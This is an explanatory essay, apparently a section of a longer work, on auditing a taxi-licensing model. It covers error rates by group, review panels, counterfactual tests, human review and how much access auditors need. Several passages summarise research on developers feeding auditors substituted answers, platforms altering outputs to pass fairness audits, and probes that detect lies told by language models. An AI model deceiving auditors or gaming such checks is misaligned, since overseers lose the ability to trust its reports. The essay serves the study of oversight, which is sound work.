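A qualified applicant in group B is almost five times as likely to be refused as one in group A. This happens because a smaller share of group B qualifies, so more of its members get the low score, including some who do qualify. Mathematicians have proved that when the share of people who qualify differs between groups, an imperfect model whose scores mean the same in both groups can't equalise both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that the model counts group membership against anyone.

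Error rates by group show which groups the model's mistakes harm, and they help the office decide where to look. The office might find, for example, that qualified people in group B mostly have foreign driving records that the model can't use, and ask an officer to read those files. Wang and colleagues call such statistics diagnostics, meaning symptoms of an injustice that may lie outside the model. The rates don't show whether a particular applicant qualifies, even when they are equal across groups.

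### A fresh decision by a panel

A panel can test the model against the licensing rules themselves. The office draws 300 of the model's recent refusals and mixes them with 300 approvals, so that nobody can guess the model's answer from the batch. Three officers get the complete files, including the text of any complaint, but not the score or the decision. Each applies the current rules and records a decision and the ground for it before talking to the others. Ideally, none of them supplied training labels.

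Having a second officer decide an old case measures how consistent officers are. The panel instead has to cite a current rule for every refusal, which makes it harder to refuse out of a habit with no basis in the rules.

If the panel would have licensed 30 of the 300 refused drivers, about 10% of the model's refusals are mistaken, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 14%. Using three officers reduces the panel's own errors. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right in

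$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%$$

of cases. They won't err independently if all three distrust the same district. Removing addresses from the files would help with that, but the office has to suspect the problem first. The work is also slow. At 20 minutes a file, three officers would need 600 hours in total for 600 files.

### Changing one fact

The test that exposed the St George's program works equally well on the taxi model. It shows that this applicant would have got a licence without the deduction for home district. The deduction doesn't change the outcome for everyone, since someone from the same district who scores 0.75 would get a licence despite it.

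An auditor should also change facts that ought to matter. The model should grant a licence on a clean file and refuse one when a driving ban is added to that file. A model that refuses everybody would pass every test that changes only irrelevant facts, but it would fail this one.

Some facts about an applicant, such as address and driving school, usually change together. If the model infers the district from the school, changing only the address won't change the score, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the district has no influence. Changing both could reveal the influence, but a difference in score might then come from the quality of the school's teaching. The auditor needs to know something about the city as well as the model to choose sensible comparisons.

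A paired test can show that the office refused this driver for a bad reason, but it can't rule out a good reason in the file that the model didn't use.

### An official who can be questioned

Unlike a test, an officer with authority over the case can decide it. The officer reads the file and forms a view before seeing the score, writes down the ground for the decision, and answers the applicant's questions. If there is no ground for refusal, the officer grants the licence. People do misreport their reasons, but the applicant can check the stated reason against the file and the rules, and can correct a mistake in the file. Wang and colleagues recall a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. In many cases the data were wrong and the parents could not get the decision corrected.

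The officer needs the power to reverse the model's output, which Australia's aged-care assessors lacked. An officer who has that power may still never use it, so the office can add, unannounced, 50 files on which the panel has already found the model wrong. If the officer confirms the model's decision in 48 of them, the officer isn't reviewing the decisions.

Some administrative lawyers have proposed an "administrative Turing test" to build human review into everyday work. A caseworker and a model each draft a decision on the same application. A senior official, who doesn't know who wrote which draft, picks the one that decides and explains the case more convincingly, then finishes and signs it. The signed decision joins the training data. The test is named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, in which a judge puts typed questions to a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine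 passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Similarly, an agency would use the model's drafts only if an official can't immediately tell them from a person's.

A second version randomly assigns each incoming case to the model or a caseworker for drafting, and a senior official finishes all the drafts. In both versions, people keep deciding new cases from scratch, so practice can change. For example, caseworkers might start to treat a newly recognised illness as serious under the Danish rules on compensating parents, and the model would then learn to do the same from their decisions. The version with two drafts saves little drafting time, though, because a caseworker still drafts every decision.

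The test's weakness is that two drafts can be indistinguishable and both bad. A model trained on old letters may cite a complaint when the refusal depended on the district, and its draft would still read like an officer's. The caseworker may make the same mistake if they share the habit that shaped the training data. An official who picks the more convincing draft may also be picking it only because it is better written.

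The proposal is much stronger if the official has to check each stated ground against the file before signing.

### How much an auditor needs to see

An outside body that wants to test the model has to decide what access to demand from the office. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. Black-box access lets auditors submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, and outside-the-box access covers material such as documents, code and training data. The paper argues that black-box access is too little because auditors can't try every input, a system can pass simple discrimination tests despite biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the tests can alter the answers.

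An algorithm auditor disagrees in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that whoever repairs the system can look for the cause. The auditor uses all the available records of how the system treated real people, so does not need to invent inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) takes a middle position, that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and some audits may need more.

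Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much the extra access helps auditors. They trained neural networks, called probes, to audit other models, and varied how much of the audited model a probe could see and how many queries and parameters it had. The number of parameters represented the auditor's computing power.

In the first experiment, the probes estimated a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The researchers trained 1,650 small models to have a wide range of gaps, using artificial data with five inputs, one of which was group membership. For each estimate, a probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses. At the lowest level of access, each response was only a yes or no. Higher levels added the raw score and then the model's three hidden layers, the intermediate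 calculations between input and output.

| What the auditor got more of | Fall in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Queries | 4 to 10 percentage points, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters |
| Computing power | 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries |
| Access to the model | 1 to 3 points |

Access mattered least because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs. The main difficulty is having too few of them. If an auditor simply compares the licence rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ applicants, the standard error of the gap is

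$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If both groups' rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference between them is 10 percentage points with 50 applicants per group and 1 point with 5,000 per group.

In the second experiment, the developer gave dishonest answers. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer returned the model's response to a different one, chosen to reverse the prediction while keeping the model's confidence about the same. The experiment used another 1,500 small models and up to 1,400 query points for each. Probes given only the yes-or-no answers had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters they had.

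Suppose an auditor submits the file of a driver from district 7, and the office answers "grant". Many real applicants get that answer, so it doesn't show which file the office ran. If the office ran a different one, the auditor could tell from the answer only by already knowing what the model does with this driver. The model's internal calculations carry traces of the file it processed, so they may reveal the mismatch. On average, giving a probe for such mismatches the raw score raised its AUC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, bringing the AUC to roughly 0.69. That is enough to raise suspicion but is weak evidence about a single answer. Using more than about 100 query points per model hardly helped.

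A third experiment tested probes for detecting lies told by four large language models, which is relevant if an office uses one to answer questions about its decisions. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, the AUC was 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Even with full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that weren't in the probes' training data.

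These results support each side of the dispute on a different point. An auditor with outputs and plenty of data can measure a gap between groups if the answers are honest, but an auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers can't tell whether they are. The exact figures come from small models and artificial data, and Goyal and colleagues note that other methods might do better with the same resources, but the reason the yes-or-no probes failed should also apply to larger models.

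An auditor who sees the internal calculations can still be deceived. In the experiment, the dishonest developer ran the substitute input through the real model. An office could instead show auditors a second, fairer model, and that model's internal calculations would be consistent with its answers. To guard against this, the auditor can require a fingerprint of the model in advance and replay some logged decisions on the model.

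### Knowing some of the answers in advance

An auditor who can't see inside the model can label a set of cases independently and compare the model's answers with those labels. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study a platform that changes as few answers as possible to look fair, and an auditor who suspects manipulation if too many answers differ from the labels. They prove that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always avoid detection by choosing answers that look both fair and honest. The taxi office has its own archive of old decisions, so an auditor shouldn't rely on them as labels. Fresh decisions by a panel would be better, as long as the office hasn't seen them.

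Secret labels still leave some room for cheating. Suppose a model's unaltered answers would differ from the labels on 70 of 1,000 files, and the auditor tolerates 100 differences to avoid false accusations. The office can then change at least 30 answers. If it turns 30 refusals into grants for the 150 drivers with foreign licences, their grant rate appears to rise by 20 percentage points without exceeding the auditor's limit.

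In tests on American census records and photographs of celebrities, platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points between groups. The gap they could hide shrank to zero for an easy task, recognising smiles, as the audit grew towards 5,000 queries, but some of it remained for the other tasks. Even models that haven't been manipulated make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more differences between a model's answers and the auditor's labels. The method also cannot detect the manipulation if those labels show no gap between the groups, because the altered answers then look as the auditor expected.

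All of this assumes that the platform can recognise the auditor's queries. If the law allows it, an oversight body could send test applications through the ordinary form. It could also ask past applicants for their letters and compare them with the answers the office gave the auditor.

### What would settle the driver's case

Most of this evidence could be strong and still not show whether the driver who scored 0.41 was rightly refused. If a panel upheld 98% of the model's refusals, an office that refuses 3,000 drivers a year would still wrongly refuse about 60 of them. A driver who scored that close to the threshold is more likely than most to be among them.

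*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a decision-maker isn't entitled to assume that a rule suits a particular person just because it is highly accurate on average. Usually nobody can identify the exceptions in advance. Before applying the rule, the decision-maker should take care to exclude the possibility that this person is an exception, and should take more care when a mistake would do more harm. The person doesn't have to prove a mistake first. The paper cites *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a sentencing court has to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence.

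They propose looking at how well the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. The taxi model reduces a whole complaint to the word "minor", its score is close to the threshold, and a refusal costs the driver a livelihood. All of that points towards having an officer read the file. The other possible findings help the driver to different degrees:

| Finding | What follows for this driver |
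|---|---|
| Drivers with higher scores have fewer accidents | Nothing about whether this driver qualifies |
| The model wrongly refuses 25% of qualified drivers in the applicant's group and 5% in another | A reason to reread the group's refusals, including this one |
| A panel would reverse 10% of all refusals | A reason to reread this file, especially with a score near the threshold |
| Without the home district, the score is 0.56 | The refusal can't stand as made, but someone still has to decide the application |
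| An authorised officer reads the file and finds no ground for refusal | The driver gets the licence |

The officer would first confirm that the driver has no current ban and then read the complaint. If it is about a late pickup, the rules give no ground for refusal. If it describes a near miss with a passenger in the car, the officer may find the incident serious regardless of the data, and weigh it against the rest of the driver's record. A refusal on that ground would be a new decision, which the driver could challenge. It might justify withholding the licence from then on, but not the earlier automated refusal.

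### Whether to predict at all

Some critics think better evidence can't justify certain uses of a model. Wang and colleagues criticise what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They found 47 potential examples and examined eight influential ones, including tools for bail, hiring and lending, against seven objections. Every objection had at least partial evidence in every case. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate unless the developer can answer the objections, so that critics don't have to prove harm each time.

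In one hypothetical example, an American state abolishes the minimum driving age and licenses teenagers who pass a driving test and have a low predicted risk of accidents. Neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get a licence. Families can't plan, because nobody knows when a child will qualify. A teenager can appeal, but not effectively, because nobody can explain the refusal.

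The taxi model is outside this definition because it predicts what an officer would decide. Wang and colleagues see limits in that approach too. For instance, a model trained on doctors' readings of scans won't learn to recognise a disease that the doctors always missed. Their main objection still matters to the taxi office, because an obvious way to improve the model would be to train it on accidents instead of officers' decisions, which would make it the kind of system they criticise.

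*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that we should settle whether a system should have power over people before asking whether it uses that power fairly. It also argues that critics of automated decisions often rely on an underdeveloped idea of legitimacy. Wang and colleagues avoid adopting a particular theory of legitimacy, but they require at minimum that a system achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

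The argument in "Against Predictive Optimization" depends on evidence about actual systems, and that evidence is uneven. The paper chose its eight systems partly because their effects are severe, and much of the support for individual objections is partial or circumstantial. Human decisions can be bad too, as the New York bail study showed. A general rule against prediction would be too strong, and the paper accepts that some applications may be legitimate. It is still reasonable to make the taxi office prove its case, because by the paper's criteria a system needs more scrutiny when the consequences are severe and people have no alternative. A taxi driver usually can't apply to another licensing office.

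Their alternatives include written eligibility categories and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. A lottery would make sense only if the city limited the number of licences. Written categories suit the taxi office because a simple program can check for a driving ban and an officer can judge whether a complaint is serious. The office could keep the model to approve straightforward applications quickly, as Canada does with some visas, but it would not refuse any driver because of a prediction.
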